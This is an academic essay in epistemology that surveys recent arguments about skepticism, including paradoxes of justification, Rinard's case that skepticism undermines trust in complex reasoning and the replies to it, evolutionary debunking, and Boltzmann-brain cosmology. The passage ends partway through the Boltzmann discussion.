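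Many philosophers now discuss skepticism without imagining anyone who argues for it. Pritchard (2000), in *Doubt Undogmatized*, contrasts skepticism as somebody's position with skepticism as a paradox, a set of claims that are each plausible but together lead to an absurd conclusion. If someone holds skepticism as a position, one can fairly reply that he cannot hold it coherently. That reply does not work against a paradox, because everybody accepts the plausible claims. Crispin Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, recommends dropping "The Sceptic" from the discussion altogether. Showing that a real opponent contradicts himself can defeat him, but finding a contradiction among one's own beliefs does not resolve it.

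Suppose Ana finds each of these claims plausible:

1. She is justified in believing that it will rain on Tuesday.
2. A belief is justified only if another justified belief supports it, in a chain of support that never returns to a belief already used.
3. Nobody has an endless chain of justified beliefs.

The three claims cannot all be true. If her belief about rain is justified, and every justified belief needs a new one behind it, then she has an endless chain of beliefs, which the third claim denies. The claims would conflict even if she had found them on a slip of paper in the street, whether or not the person who wrote them believed them.

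So at least one of the three claims is false, but the conflict does not show which. A skeptic gives up the claim about rain, a foundationalist gives up the demand for further reasons, and an infinitist gives up the claim that nobody has an endless chain. Each becomes consistent by rejecting only one claim, so consistency does not require anyone to give up all three, let alone everything else she believes.

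Since at most two of the three claims are true, Ana's credences in them can add up to at most 2. She could have a credence of two thirds in each, or 0.95 in the claim about rain, 0.1 in the demand for reasons and 0.95 in the claim about endless chains. In general, if *n* claims cannot all be true, the credences can add up to at most *n* − 1. With ten claims, she could have a credence of 0.9 in every one of them. So the more premises a skeptic needs, the more confident Ana can remain in each, including the ordinary belief he wants her to give up.

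Brock and Glasgow (2022), in *The paradox paradox*, define a paradox more strictly. On their definition, a person who knows that the whole set of claims is inconsistent may still rationally find the claims in any smaller selection plausible together. They argue that this conflicts with a norm of rationality. Ana's case illustrates the difficulty. If any two of the three pairs of claims were true, all three claims would be true, which is impossible. So the probabilities of the pairs add up to at most 1, and at most one pair can be more likely than not. When her credence in each claim is two thirds, her credence in each pair should be only one third. She can reasonably find every claim plausible by itself, but thinking that every pair is probably true is a mistake she should correct whether or not she ever meets a skeptic.

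### Choosing what to give up

Adam Leite, whose book Wright discusses, thinks ordinary convictions are enough to answer doubts about the external world. On his view, Ana can reject the claim that she does not know she is awake, because she knows what dreams are like and her experience at the breakfast table is nothing like them. Wright finds this unsatisfying. He compares it to answering Zeno's arguments against motion by saying that of course things move.

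Wright gives another example, a row of colour patches running from scarlet to cobalt blue, in which nobody can tell any patch from the next. It seems obvious that if two patches look exactly alike and one looks red, so does the other. Applied from patch to patch along the row, this principle implies that the blue patch looks red. According to Wright, anyone who rejects the principle because of this result must give a better account of colour words, one that explains why the principle was tempting. Otherwise they may have to concede, as Michael Dummett once suggested, that colour words are inconsistent.

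Wright is correct that picking a claim to reject does not solve the puzzle. But his example also suggests that a person can know which claim to reject before she can explain what is wrong with it. For instance, people judge whether the last patch looks blue without first needing a theory of colour words.

A skeptic may reply that the choice is easy with the patches but not with the regress. On his view, if Ana has no principled way to choose among her three claims, she has a reason to suspend judgment on all of them. This is a good reply if the claims are equally plausible to her. She would also suspend judgment if three equally reliable witnesses gave accounts that could not all be true.

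The claims are probably not equally plausible. The other two together imply that none of her beliefs is justified. She should be at least as confident that *some* belief of hers is justified as she is that her belief about rain is justified. The skeptic may object that her confidence is not evidence, but he takes his premises from what she finds plausible. He cannot rely on her finding the demand for reasons plausible while ignoring that she finds other things more plausible.

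If she still cannot tell whether the demand for reasons or the claim about endless chains is false, she can suspend judgment on each and believe that at least one is false. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose totals do not agree knows there is an error somewhere and looks for it without crossing out every entry.

The skeptic must also check that Ana accepts the premises he borrows from her. Pritchard reconstructs Descartes's dreaming argument as moving from "I cannot tell by reflection that I am not dreaming" to "I cannot know that I am not dreaming". This step assumes that knowledge requires grounds one can find by reflection, which externalists deny. If Ana never accepted that assumption, the conflict is not among her own beliefs.

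Wright thinks that ordinary people do hold demanding standards, as they show when they criticise others for bias or gullibility. In his example, a teacher runs a physics experiment that a pressure leak would spoil. The teacher has not checked the clamps his pupils attached and has no view about whether they leaked, but he announces that the readings confirm the hypothesis. Almost everyone would call this irrational, and in doing so would accept that a person should not claim support from evidence while keeping an open mind about something that would undermine it.

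Wright builds a paradox from this standard. If Ana claims to know the time from a glance at her watch, she has to accept that the watch has not stopped, that her eyes are working, and that there is an external world which people can largely recognise by perception. She can check the watch against another clock, but she can't use her eyes to establish that perception tells her about the world, because she would already have to accept that it does before she could rationally rely on what she saw. The paradox concerns her right to *claim* knowledge, so she might still have the knowledge. It is a more plausible example of a conflict within ordinary thinking than the regress, because most people would criticise the teacher, but few have ever thought that every belief needs another to support it.

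### Borrowing logic as well

A skeptic who borrows every premise still relies on logic to say that the premises conflict, but he can borrow the logic too. Ana already accepts that contradictory claims cannot both be true, so the conflict is a problem for her even if he suspends judgment about it.

Hume held that a skeptical argument begins with as much authority as reason has at the time and weakens itself as it weakens reason, until both "vanish away into nothing". He therefore thought it unfair to dismiss such arguments by saying that strong skeptical reasoning shows reason has some authority, while weak skeptical reasoning cannot overthrow anything. His account fits a borrowed argument well, because such an argument has only as much force for Ana as she gives to the logic behind it.

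But the same fact limits how far the argument can take her. If she suspended judgment about whether contradictory claims can both be true, she would no longer have any reason to think that her three claims conflict, or to give up her belief about rain. She would also have stopped believing the rule that she should suspend judgment when she has no principled way to choose. Hume is right that the argument's collapse would not by itself restore her old beliefs. Still, if the forecast inclined her to expect rain, she would have no argument left for resisting it. Borrowed premises can give her a reason to revise some of her beliefs as long as she keeps others, including enough logic to see the conflict. She could no longer accept that reason if she believed nothing.

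## Is it rational to accept an argument that discredits all complex arguments?

Someone who doubts only the external world seems better placed than a universal skeptic, because he can still believe that his argument is a good one. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Susanna Rinard argues that he must also distrust every long argument, including the one that led him to this distrust. She concludes that rationality requires people to believe that external-world skepticism is false.

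Many philosophers think that nobody can reason a committed skeptic out of his position. Timothy Williamson, whom Rinard quotes, said that philosophers' treatments of skepticism are "better at prevention than at cure". Rinard wants to change the skeptic's mind using only premises a skeptic could accept.

### The brain in a vat

Rinard compares two hypotheses. In Normal, the world is largely as Ana believes it is. In BIV, she is a bodiless brain in a vat, and everything appears to her exactly as it does in Normal. The argument about justification, which Rinard also makes about knowledge, runs as follows.

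1. Ana's basic evidence about the external world consists only of how it appears to her.
2. These appearances are neutral between Normal and BIV.
3. Apart from the evidence, neither hypothesis is more worthy of belief than the other.
4. So she is not justified in believing that BIV is false. (From 1 to 3.)
5. If she is not justified in believing Q, and she knows that P entails Q, then she is not justified in believing P.
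6. So there are many claims about the external world that she is not justified in believing. (From 4 and 5.)

Premise 2 looks safe, because both hypotheses entail that Ana has exactly the experiences she has. If E stands for those experiences, the rules of probability give

P(Normal|E) / P(BIV|E) = [P(Normal) / P(BIV)] × [P(E|Normal) / P(E|BIV)]

The last fraction is 1 divided by 1, so the experiences don't change the ratio. If Ana had started by giving Normal a thousand times the probability of BIV, she could keep that ratio forever. The skeptic therefore depends heavily on premise 3. He has to deny that Normal is simpler or more unified, or deny that simplicity makes a hypothesis more worthy of belief.

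Premise 5 is the closure principle. Suppose Ana believes that her sister is in Rome and knows that nobody in Rome is in Oslo. If Ana had no justification for believing that her sister is not in Oslo, she would have none for believing that her sister is in Rome. Similarly, having hands entails not being a bodiless brain, so by closure, if Ana had no justification for believing that she is not a bodiless brain, she would have none for believing that she has hands. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected closure for knowledge, but as Rinard points out, few philosophers reject it for justification.

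Some apparent counterexamples to closure concern a different principle, transmission. Wright's *Scepticism and Dreaming* (1991) mentions a person whose behaviour gives others reason to think that he is hoping for a phone call. If he is hoping for a call, he has a mind. But this can hardly prove that other people have minds, since interpreting his behaviour that way already assumes that they do. So justification does not always *transmit* from a claim to what it entails. It would still be unreasonable to believe that he is hoping for a call while doubting that he has a mind, and closure implies only this. Wright's *Closure and Transmission Again* (2022) observes that the standard skeptical argument seems to need only closure.

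### From the outside world to long arguments

Now suppose that the scientists who run the vat also want to deceive Ana about her past. They keep her brain alive for only one minute and supply it with false memories. Rinard calls this hypothesis BIV(NoPast). Ana's evidence about the past consists only of what she seems to remember, and she would seem to remember the same things if the hypothesis were true. By the same steps as before, most of her beliefs about the past are not justified.

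It would be arbitrary to accept one of these arguments and reject the other. Someone who says that a real past explains Ana's memories more simply than a one-minute vat does could say the same about a real world and her experiences.

Rinard calls reasoning complex when it has too many steps for a person to hold in mind at once. Most mathematical proofs and most interesting philosophical arguments are complex. By the time Ana reaches the end of a complex argument, she has only an apparent memory of going through the earlier steps. If she is not justified in trusting that memory, she seems to have no justification for the conclusion. She could not rely on written notes either, because she would have to believe that the paper exists.

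Rinard supports this step with the case of Candace, who works carefully through a complex argument and accepts its conclusion. She no longer has the steps in mind, and she has no other reason to believe the conclusion. She then learns that she has taken a drug that often makes people remember things that never happened. Candace should now suspend judgment about whether she ever went through the argument, and so about its conclusion, even if she reasoned perfectly.

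Unlike Candace, though, the skeptic has not learned anything alarming about his memory. The vat argument shows at most that nothing favours his memory over the rival hypothesis. Tyler Burge holds that beliefs about the past are no part of a person's justification for what she has proved, and that she may rely on memory unless she has a positive reason to doubt it. Rinard thinks Burge could still accept her conditional claim, because on his view a person who is not justified in trusting her memory must have such a reason. But a skeptic could accept Burge's first claim without the second, and say that he is still justified in believing an argument's conclusion even though he is not justified in believing that he went through the argument.

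It would be odd for a skeptic to rely on memory for the result of a proof while denying that he can rely on it for whether he had breakfast, but the position is not obviously incoherent. Rinard can allow for it because she aims only to show that a skeptic who shares her views about memory could reason his way out of skepticism. Many skeptics probably do share those views.

### Believing what one judges irrational

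The case for distrusting complex reasoning is itself complex, since it includes the vat argument, the parallel with the past, the point about memory and the reasons for each. Suppose Ana accepts its conclusion, that nobody is justified in believing anything on the basis of complex reasoning. She can tell that she does not have the whole argument in mind, so she believes the conclusion either because of a complex argument or for no reason. If the conclusion is true, a complex argument cannot justify her belief. And unlike 1 = 1, the conclusion is too surprising to believe for no reason. Either way, she has to regard her belief as irrational.

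Rinard then appeals to a principle she calls Anti-Denouncement: it is not rational to believe something while also believing that it is irrational for one to believe it. Her example is Randall, who is deciding whether to invest his retirement savings in the stock market. He is sure he should invest if the market will return an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the next few decades. He studies the evidence and concludes that he definitely should not believe that it will. He believes it anyway, and invests everything. Randall certainly seems irrational, and if the principle is false, it is hard to say what is wrong with his beliefs.

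Philosophers including Williamson, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson have argued against related principles. A different example shows why. Suppose a book persuades a student that it is irrational to believe anything on another person's word, yet he goes on believing that Paris is the capital of France, which he learned from a teacher. His mistake seems to lie in his new theory, and giving up his belief about Paris would hardly make him more rational. The combination may be faulty, as Anti-Denouncement implies, but the principle does not determine which belief he should drop.

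Ana's case is worse than the student's because her belief about complex reasoning counts against itself, so she cannot keep it and attribute the problem to a separate bad theory. Rinard could therefore rely on a narrower principle, that it is irrational to accept a claim that itself discredits one's only reason for accepting it. The student's belief about Paris does not violate this principle, and most people who reject the general principle could probably accept the narrower one.

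The point about misleading reasons that counted against Streumer's error theory also applies here, since a complex argument that justified Ana's belief would make it false. This part of Rinard's case is therefore strong and does not depend on the disputed principle.

### A thinker with a larger memory

The argument is complex only because of how much a person can keep in mind. Ted Sider's teaching handout *Rinard* sets out Rinard's whole case in six short lines, and many people could hold six lines in mind. It is much harder to hold the reasons for each line as well, but someone with better powers of attention might manage it. For this person the argument would be simple, so she could accept its conclusion without condemning her own belief. (She would have to keep the whole argument in view all the time, because as soon as she relied on remembering it, she would be in Ana's position.)

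Rinard considers the objection that Ana should defer to a cognitively enhanced version of herself. If Ana were unsure whether Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers can be proved, and learned that a version of herself with greater mathematical ability would believe that it can, she ought to believe it too. This suggests a general rule that people should believe whatever they rationally think cognitively enhanced versions of themselves would believe. By this rule, Ana should be a skeptic if her enhanced self would be one.

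Rinard replies that the rule is false as it stands. An enhanced Ana would believe that an enhanced Ana exists, but this gives the ordinary Ana no reason to believe it. Or suppose the enhanced Ana would believe that nobody should ever adopt a belief because an enhanced thinker would hold it. If the ordinary Ana adopted that belief because the enhanced Ana would hold it, she would again condemn her own belief. Rinard concludes that the rule fails wherever following it would make a person's position undermine itself. She suggests that people want to resemble a better thinker as a whole, and that copying one belief would make Ana less like the enhanced thinker in a more important way, since the enhanced thinker's position does not undermine itself.

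This answers the objection about what Ana should believe. But on this account, only her limited memory stops her from joining the enhanced skeptic, and the size of her memory is no evidence about whether there is an external world. Rinard can reply that the enhanced thinker might find a mistake in the premises once she could consider them all at once, but nothing in Rinard's argument makes this likely.

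A believer in universal skepticism would gain nothing from a larger memory, because his view discredits simple arguments too.

### Why not suspend judgment?

Someone who accepts Rinard's case so far may decide to suspend judgment about external-world skepticism. He finds its premises too compelling to reject and has learned that he cannot rationally accept its conclusion, so he believes that rationality requires him to suspend. Rinard calls him a confident suspender. But if he suspends judgment about the external world, he also has to suspend judgment about the past and about complex reasoning, which he used to decide that he should suspend. So he believes that he should suspend judgment while suspending judgment on whether that belief is rational, which Rinard also considers irrational.

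An *unconfident* suspender suspends judgment even about whether he should be suspending judgment. Rinard argues against him from a broader principle, Endorsement: whatever attitude a person takes to a claim, it is irrational for her to disbelieve, or suspend judgment on, the further claim that this attitude is rational. She defends Endorsement mainly by saying that the simplest theory treats belief, disbelief and suspension alike. She adds that the unconfident suspender no longer has any idea why he is so unsure, so if the sight of his hands inclines him to believe he has hands, he has no reason to resist.

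Mark Satta (2023), in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, replies that suspending judgment, unlike belief or disbelief, is the default, which a person may fall back on when she has no good reason to believe or disbelieve. Satta takes two differences from A. K. Flowerree. A person needs strong enough evidence to believe or disbelieve, but she should suspend judgment simply because her evidence is too weak for either. Suspension also doesn't commit her to a view about how the world is, as belief and disbelief do.

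Satta is more convincing here. Suppose a juror hears two experts disagree about a chemical test and cannot tell which of them is right, or even whether their testimony is good enough to settle the question. It seems sensible for her to suspend judgment on both matters. People often suspend judgment because they find their circumstances hard to assess, which counts against Rinard's view that a rational person would always recognise when her circumstances call for suspension. Endorsement also does not rule out suspending judgment about skepticism without ever asking whether it is rational to do so.

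Satta also says that the unconfident suspender has some idea why he is unsure. He still understands the arguments and can go through them again, and has lost only his confidence that they are correct.

### Could every attitude be irrational?

Rinard rejects belief and suspension, and so reaches disbelief by elimination. This works only if rationality cannot forbid all three attitudes. She argues that it cannot, because rationality is an ideal people can aspire to and be guided by, and nobody could follow guidance that ruled out every option.

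One might answer that a person in this situation should take no attitude, like Friedman's cavemen or the man interrupted by the plumber. Rinard replies that rationality could not require anyone to be ignorant or incurious, or to drop a question out of boredom or because something else came up. The remaining option is to keep thinking about the question forever. But people deliberate to reach a settled attitude, and she argues that nobody can rationally pursue a goal while believing that rationality forbids reaching it.

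Even if she is right about all this, elimination is a strange way to arrive at a belief about the world. Suppose someone offered a proof that it is irrational to believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and another that it is irrational to suspend judgment about it. We would look for a mistake in the second proof, and nobody should conclude that the number is odd. The principle behind this reaction, as Satta states it, is that it is irrational to disbelieve something when one's evidence does not support disbelieving it. This principle is at least as plausible as Endorsement, and a skeptic who finds it more plausible can give up Endorsement instead of his doubts.

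Rinard does show that rejecting skepticism is a stable position. A person who rejects it trusts complex reasoning, so she can accept Rinard's long argument without having to judge her own belief irrational. She also need not become a skeptic again when the premises next seem plausible, because she will remember what they lead to.

### Knowledge, rationality and truth

Satta's other two replies are for skeptics who want to keep their belief. One is that many skeptics deny only that people have knowledge, because they set a very high standard for it. Gillian Russell calls this weak skepticism and does not consider it scandalous. A weak skeptic can trust his memory, and therefore his complex reasoning, without claiming to know anything.

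Satta is right that Rinard's argument does not apply to this skeptic. Wright calls this position the "Russellian Retreat", after Bertrand Russell's view that people must often settle for probability, and thinks people can live with it. A universal skeptic can't adopt it, because he denies that beliefs are justified.

Finally, Satta replies that a skeptic may care more about having accurate beliefs than about being rational. Rinard argues that the skeptic's position is irrational, but not that following her principles would make his beliefs more accurate. He still thinks his evidence supports skepticism, so he may go on believing it.

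To show that this does not excuse every stubborn belief, Satta changes Randall's story. In his version, Randall believes in the 8 per cent return because a friend has shown him a financial model, but he does not understand such models. He cannot defend himself by saying that he cares only about truth, since he has good reason to think he has misread his evidence. Anetra does understand the model, and an expert confirms her reading of it. Later a reliable friend argues that her belief is irrational and that people who avoid this kind of irrationality tend to have more accurate beliefs. Anetra should become less confident even if she cares only about accuracy. Satta thinks the skeptic differs from both because the skeptic has no reason to think that he has misread his evidence or that Rinard's principles lead to truth.

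But the skeptic's own conclusion puts him in a position much like Randall's. He used complex reasoning to conclude that his evidence supports skepticism about complex reasoning. If he is right, he is not justified in believing that he reasoned correctly, or that he did the reasoning at all. Even without Rinard's conception of rationality, he can see that he has lost his grounds for thinking his belief accurate.

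In *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism*, Janvid (2025) raises four objections to Rinard. One concerns a step in her argument, and the others defend skepticism more directly. Like Satta, Janvid separates two things that Rinard treats together, in this case rationality and justification. He also objects that she has not shown anything wrong with the skeptical arguments, and that their threat therefore remains.

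Rinard admits that she does not identify a false premise. This matters more than she allows, because a claim that a person cannot rationally accept may still be true, like Moore's sentence about the rain. It may even be well supported, as when a reliable forecaster tells Ana, "It will rain tomorrow, and you do not believe it." A skeptic may similarly say that his premises are good but that he can't accept their final conclusion. The vat argument is short enough to hold in mind, so he could keep accepting it and decline to draw the conclusion about complex reasoning.

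He would then have to say what he thinks of complex reasoning. He cannot call it worthless, and he cannot call it reliable, because his premises suggest otherwise. If he suspends judgment about it, he must also suspend judgment about all of the many beliefs he bases on long arguments.

### Wright's argument about maundering

Wright tried a similar strategy in 1991, with dreams in place of the vat. On his account, a belief is "warranted" only if the believer has good reasons for it and nothing about how it arose destroys its credibility. If Ana has a vivid dream that it is raining, she may reasonably believe it. But anyone who knew that she was dreaming would give her belief no weight as evidence of rain, so it is not warranted.

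Let W(*p*) mean that Ana has a warrant available for *p*, where *p* is something she can find out only by perceiving, and let D mean that she is dreaming. Wright's version of the skeptic's argument uses two rules. Iterativity is the rule that if she has a warrant for something, she also has a warrant for believing that she has that warrant. Transmission is the rule that if she has a warrant for some claims, she has one for whatever follows from them.

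1. Not W(not-D). She has no warrant for believing that she is not dreaming.
2. W(if W(*p*), then not-D). She has a warrant for the point that nobody gets a warrant by perception while dreaming.
3. Suppose W(*p*). Then W(W(*p*)), by iterativity.
4. So W(not-D), from 2 and 3 by transmission. This contradicts 1.
5. So not W(*p*).

Wright asks what happens when the doubt extends to thinking. He first tries dreams, since mathematicians sometimes dream of "proofs" that turn out to be nonsense. But some dreamers may reason perfectly well, so he defines a worse condition, *maundering*, which feels normal but rules out both perception and competent reasoning. Reasoning can fail without the thinker noticing, as in Wright's example of a hypnotised man who confidently goes through a proof line by line although he cannot follow it.

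If maundering replaces dreaming, the argument concludes that Ana has no warrant for anything she can find out only by thinking. But premise 2 is one of those things, so the conclusion contradicts it. The premises therefore cannot both be true. Wright argues that this discredits the dreaming argument too. He suspects that premise 1 is at fault, and that people may have some warrants they never had to earn.

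In *The Exorcist's Nightmare*, Tymoczko and Vogel (1992) reply that the skeptic borrows his premises from people who trust reason, so they are the ones who must resolve any contradiction. They add that the fault may lie in Wright's rules. Consider the sentence "I do not have warrant for this statement", and suppose Ana has a warrant for it. By transmission, she has a warrant for believing that she has no warrant for the sentence. By iterativity, she also has a warrant for believing that she does have one. Nobody can have warrants for two contradictory claims, so she has no warrant for the sentence. But that is what the sentence states, and she has just proved it, so she does have a warrant for it. If Wright's rules lead to a contradiction without any mention of maundering, he cannot be sure that premise 1 causes the other contradiction.

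Their most damaging point is that a skeptic does not need iterativity. If Berlioz was French, John Major is not falsely dreaming that Berlioz was French. If Major has no warrant for believing that he is not falsely dreaming this, he has no warrant for believing that Berlioz was French. This argument has the same form as the vat argument, and Wright's objection does not apply to it. Rinard starts from the more common form for this reason, and uses memory instead of maundering to connect doubt about the world with doubt about reasoning. Her connection is better because she does not have to invent a new condition.

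### Is the argument refuted or idle?

Dixon (2022), in *The insignificance of philosophical skepticism*, tries to turn the closure argument against itself without mentioning memory. The usual argument is that Ana does not know she has hands, because if she did, she would also know she is not a brain in a vat, and she does not know that. Dixon asks whether she could know the argument's conclusion.

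Dixon imagines that Ana's brain is incompatible with the vat's computer program, so that if she were in a vat, every simulated object would have "BIV Simulated Object" written on it in big red letters. He calls this the Anti-BIV hypothesis. If it were true, he argues, Ana could look at her unmarked hands and know that she had them. She cannot tell from her experience whether this hypothesis is true, just as she cannot tell whether she is in an ordinary vat. So by the skeptic's own reasoning, she does not know that the hypothesis is false, and therefore does not know that she does not know she has hands.

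A sound argument would put someone who knows its premises in a position to know its conclusion. The skeptic then has to say that this person both knows and does not know the conclusion. He can avoid this contradiction only by admitting that nobody can know his premises. Dixon thinks the argument would then give no support to its conclusion and be "epistemically idle".

The Anti-BIV hypothesis does not seem to do what Dixon needs. Ana could not tell that her brain was incompatible with the program, and Dixon grants that she would still not know that she was not in a vat. By the closure principle, she would then still not know that she had hands. So the skeptic can say that she does not meet the conditions for knowledge in this case. Dixon warns that the skeptic may not assume his conclusion to defend a premise. But the skeptic would be answering with premises that Dixon has granted for the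 sake of argument.

The charge of idleness also assumes that the skeptic must give people knowledge, or at least justification. Wright thinks the skeptic needs only to leave people without justification for denying that his premises are all true. Suppose Ana has no such justification. If she were justified in rejecting the conclusion, she would be justified in denying that the premises are all true, because true premises would make the conclusion true. So she is not justified in rejecting the conclusion, even if no one has established the premises. Dixon accepts that the argument succeeds if it is meant only to show that people must revise some of their basic commitments about knowledge, provided that his contradiction is genuine.

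### The Pyrrhonian way out

Janvid's last objection is that if Rinard has found something self-undermining in skepticism, a skeptic can use the result to support Pyrrhonian skepticism. This is a natural development, since Sextus accepted that his argument against proof removed itself along with the other proofs. A Pyrrhonist who followed Rinard's argument would be an unconfident suspender, and Rinard's main objection to that position relies on the doubtful principle of Endorsement. The Pyrrhonist also need not claim that his suspension is rational, because he reports only that he has been unable to decide.

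Rinard's argument will not persuade every skeptic, but it makes it much harder to doubt the external world while trusting everything else. Someone who thinks that appearances never favour the ordinary world over the vat has to doubt his memory too, and then most of his reasoning. He can accept this and become a Pyrrhonist, though he will have no reason to offer anyone for joining him. Or he can reject a premise. The obvious one to reject is premise 3, that Normal deserves no more credence than BIV before the evidence comes in, since the arguments about the world and the past both depend on it. Rinard gives him a motive for rejecting it, but he would still have to explain why Normal deserves more credence than BIV before the evidence comes in.

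## Can evidence show that our thinking is unreliable throughout?

A skeptic who uses the vat argument has no evidence that Ana is a brain in a vat and claims only that she cannot rule it out. Other arguments start from apparent discoveries: that natural selection shaped human minds, that the universe may last long enough for brains to form by chance, and that informed people disagree about nearly every philosophical claim. If these gave Ana grounds to distrust her thinking, she would be like someone who learns she has taken a drug that distorts memory. But people made these discoveries by thinking, so accepting any of the arguments would also give her reason to doubt the evidence for it.

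### Minds shaped by natural selection

Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, states the argument from evolution roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the processes by which people form beliefs.
2. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction.
3. False beliefs can help people survive and reproduce as much as true ones.
4. So people are not justified in believing that these processes are reliable.

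The processes may still be reliable even if the conclusion is true. Suppose Ana learns that a television station promotes its forecasters for popularity, regardless of accuracy. Her forecaster may still be accurate, but she can no longer treat his promotion as evidence that he is.

Most critics attack premise 3. False beliefs can be as useful as true ones, but this does not show that they usually are. Some, such as mistaking a cliff edge for a path, make people less likely to survive and have children. The step to the conclusion also assumes that people have no other reason to trust their minds. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued only that natural selection does not guarantee reliable thinking. Machuca takes this to imply that people are not justified in trusting their thinking unless they have other reasons to do so.

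Alvin Plantinga used a similar argument in 1993 against naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the natural world. He argued that a naturalist should be agnostic about how probable it is that our minds are reliable, given naturalism, evolution and the kinds of beliefs we form. The naturalist then has a reason not to trust any of his beliefs, including his belief in naturalism and evolution, so he cannot rationally accept both even if both are true. Plantinga allowed that selection might favour reliable perception and memory, since survival depends on them, but thought this would not extend to logic, mathematics or science.

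Many philosophers have used evolution more narrowly, to discredit belief in objective moral facts. They take their evidence from biology and don't question it, whereas the broader argument discredits the thinking of biologists too. Richard Fumerton calls an argument epistemically self-refuting if the truth of its conclusion would imply that nobody is justified in accepting its premises. According to Machuca, Henry Sidgwick seems to have been the first to raise this objection to evolutionary debunking, in 1876.

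The complaint depends on the often unstated principle that a person's beliefs are justified only if she is also justified in believing that the processes behind them are reliable. William Alston rejected this principle, as many foundationalists do. If he is right, the argument does not refute itself, but Ana would lose only her belief that her mind is reliable and would keep her beliefs about rain and biology. The skeptic needs the principle to extend his doubt to all beliefs, but if he accepts it, his own premises lose their support.

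### A gauge that reports its own failure

People who say that a skeptical argument cancels itself, and that we may therefore carry on as before, need some further reason for carrying on. Suppose the digital display on Ana's barometer shows the words "Fault: this display is unreliable." If the message is true, nothing on the display deserves trust, including the message, but hardly anyone would accept that Ana can therefore ignore it and go on relying on the barometer. Machuca reports that Andrew Moon, who thinks global debunking arguments defeat themselves, also holds that they may still defeat the beliefs they target.

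Ana could instead use the message in a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which one assumes something and derives a contradiction from it. If everything on the display were correct, the message would be correct, and the display would be unreliable. So something on the display is wrong. She has shown this without trusting the gauge, but she has not shown that the sensor is broken, because the message may be the display's only error.

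To work out how likely a fault is, Ana needs to know how often working and broken gauges show such messages. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, uses this method on a similar case, in which someone swallows a pill and then reads on the bottle that it makes people hallucinate random text on pill labels. Suppose that one gauge in 100 is broken on any given morning, that a broken gauge shows the fault message one time in 100, and that a working one shows it one time in 10,000. Out of a million gauges, 10,000 are broken and 100 of these show the message, while 990,000 work and 99 of these show it. Ana should therefore be about 50 per cent confident that her gauge is broken.

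She can stay at that figure because she does not assume that what the gauge displays is true. Her evidence is that the message appeared, which is about as likely to happen through a fault as through a false alarm. The result would differ if broken gauges displayed random strings of letters. They would almost never spell out an English sentence, so the message would be strong evidence against that kind of fault. Elga makes the same point about the pill, since a drug that produced random letters would hardly ever produce a readable label.

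But Ana relies on her eyes, on arithmetic and on what she knows about other gauges. If the evolutionary argument discredits all thinking, it also discredits any such calculation about the mind. And nobody can compare their own mind with others that they independently know to be reliable or unreliable.

The skeptic can still offer a *reductio*. W. V. Quine, whom Machuca quotes, thought a skeptic was within his rights "in assuming science in order to refute science". The skeptic assumes that human thinking is reliable, uses it to establish the facts about evolution, and concludes that nobody is justified in thinking it reliable. This shows that something has gone wrong, but premise 3 and the principle that Alston rejected are products of human thinking too, as is Ana's belief that she can usually tell when it is raining. As with her conflicting claims about the regress, she can keep the belief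 about rain and give up one of the others.

### Brains that form by chance

According to the statistical physics that Ludwig Boltzmann helped to found in the nineteenth century, particles moving at random will form any arrangement, given enough time. One such arrangement is a brain exactly like Ana's, with all her apparent memories, which would last a moment and then fall apart. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain.

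In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimates that Boltzmann brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), a number so small that the choice of units for time and volume makes no difference. A region as large as the visible universe that lasted about 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of the universe, would almost certainly never contain one. If it lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds, it would contain about e^(10¹²²) of them, because 10⁶⁶ is negligible beside 10¹²². Carroll allows for at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers in either case. The leading cosmological model arguably describes a universe that lasts forever and keeps a slight temperature, though Carroll doubts that this is enough to produce Boltzmann brains.

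The skeptical argument then runs as follows.

1. The evidence supports a cosmology in which the universe lasts almost for ever and random fluctuations go on producing observers.
2. In such a universe, nearly all observers with Ana's experiences are brief fluctuations with false memories.
3. If nearly all observers with her experiences are fluctuations, she should be confident that she is one.
4. So she should be confident that her memories are false.

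One might reply that Ana has arms and legs, and that astronomers still find radiation left over from the Big Bang whenever they look again. In Carroll's imagined dialogue between two scientists, one answers that arms, telescopes and radiation can also form by chance, as can a memory of having looked twice. Whatever evidence Ana cites, far more fluctuations than ordinary people would have it too.

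But if she is a fluctuation, her beliefs about cosmology also came into her head by chance, and she has no reason to accept the first premise. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, and says that "they cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". Rinard's argument about memory and long reasoning has the same form, but here the doubt about memory comes from physics.

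Carroll concludes that scientists should give such theories a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at any evidence. He grants that this does not prove them false. If he is right, physicists can rule out models that fit all their observations. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that this would be a very useful tool, but an objection of Elga's, which Maggiani reports in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, gives reason to be suspicious of it. Suppose people built a system that would create vast numbers of deceived simulated observers if a nuclear war began. By Carroll's rule, they should be nearly certain that deceived observers will never outnumber the rest, so they could be nearly certain that either there will be no nuclear war or something will stop the system from working. But building the system should not make anyone so confident of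 that.

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks ordinary probability theory is enough to reject them. Suppose two universes are equally likely beforehand. The small one contains ten people, all with orderly experiences. The large one contains the same ten plus a million chance observers, of whom a thousand happen to have orderly experiences like Ana's and the rest have jumbled ones. If Ana reasons as though she were picked at random from all the observers in her universe, her chance of having orderly experiences is 100 per cent in the small universe and about 0.1 per cent in the large one. Since her experiences are orderly, she should be about 99.9 per cent confident that the universe is small.

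Elga uses a rule of this kind and notes that it is disputed. Carroll objects that it lets people settle too many questions about the world without investigating it. For example, if there might be a trillion intelligent creatures living in Jupiter's atmosphere, the mere fact that we are human would be strong evidence that they do not exist. He thinks Ana should compare herself only with observers who share her evidence. Both universes contain some, so her evidence favours neither. In the large one, 1,000 of the 1,010 such observers are fluctuations, so her credence that she is a fluctuation should be about 0.495.

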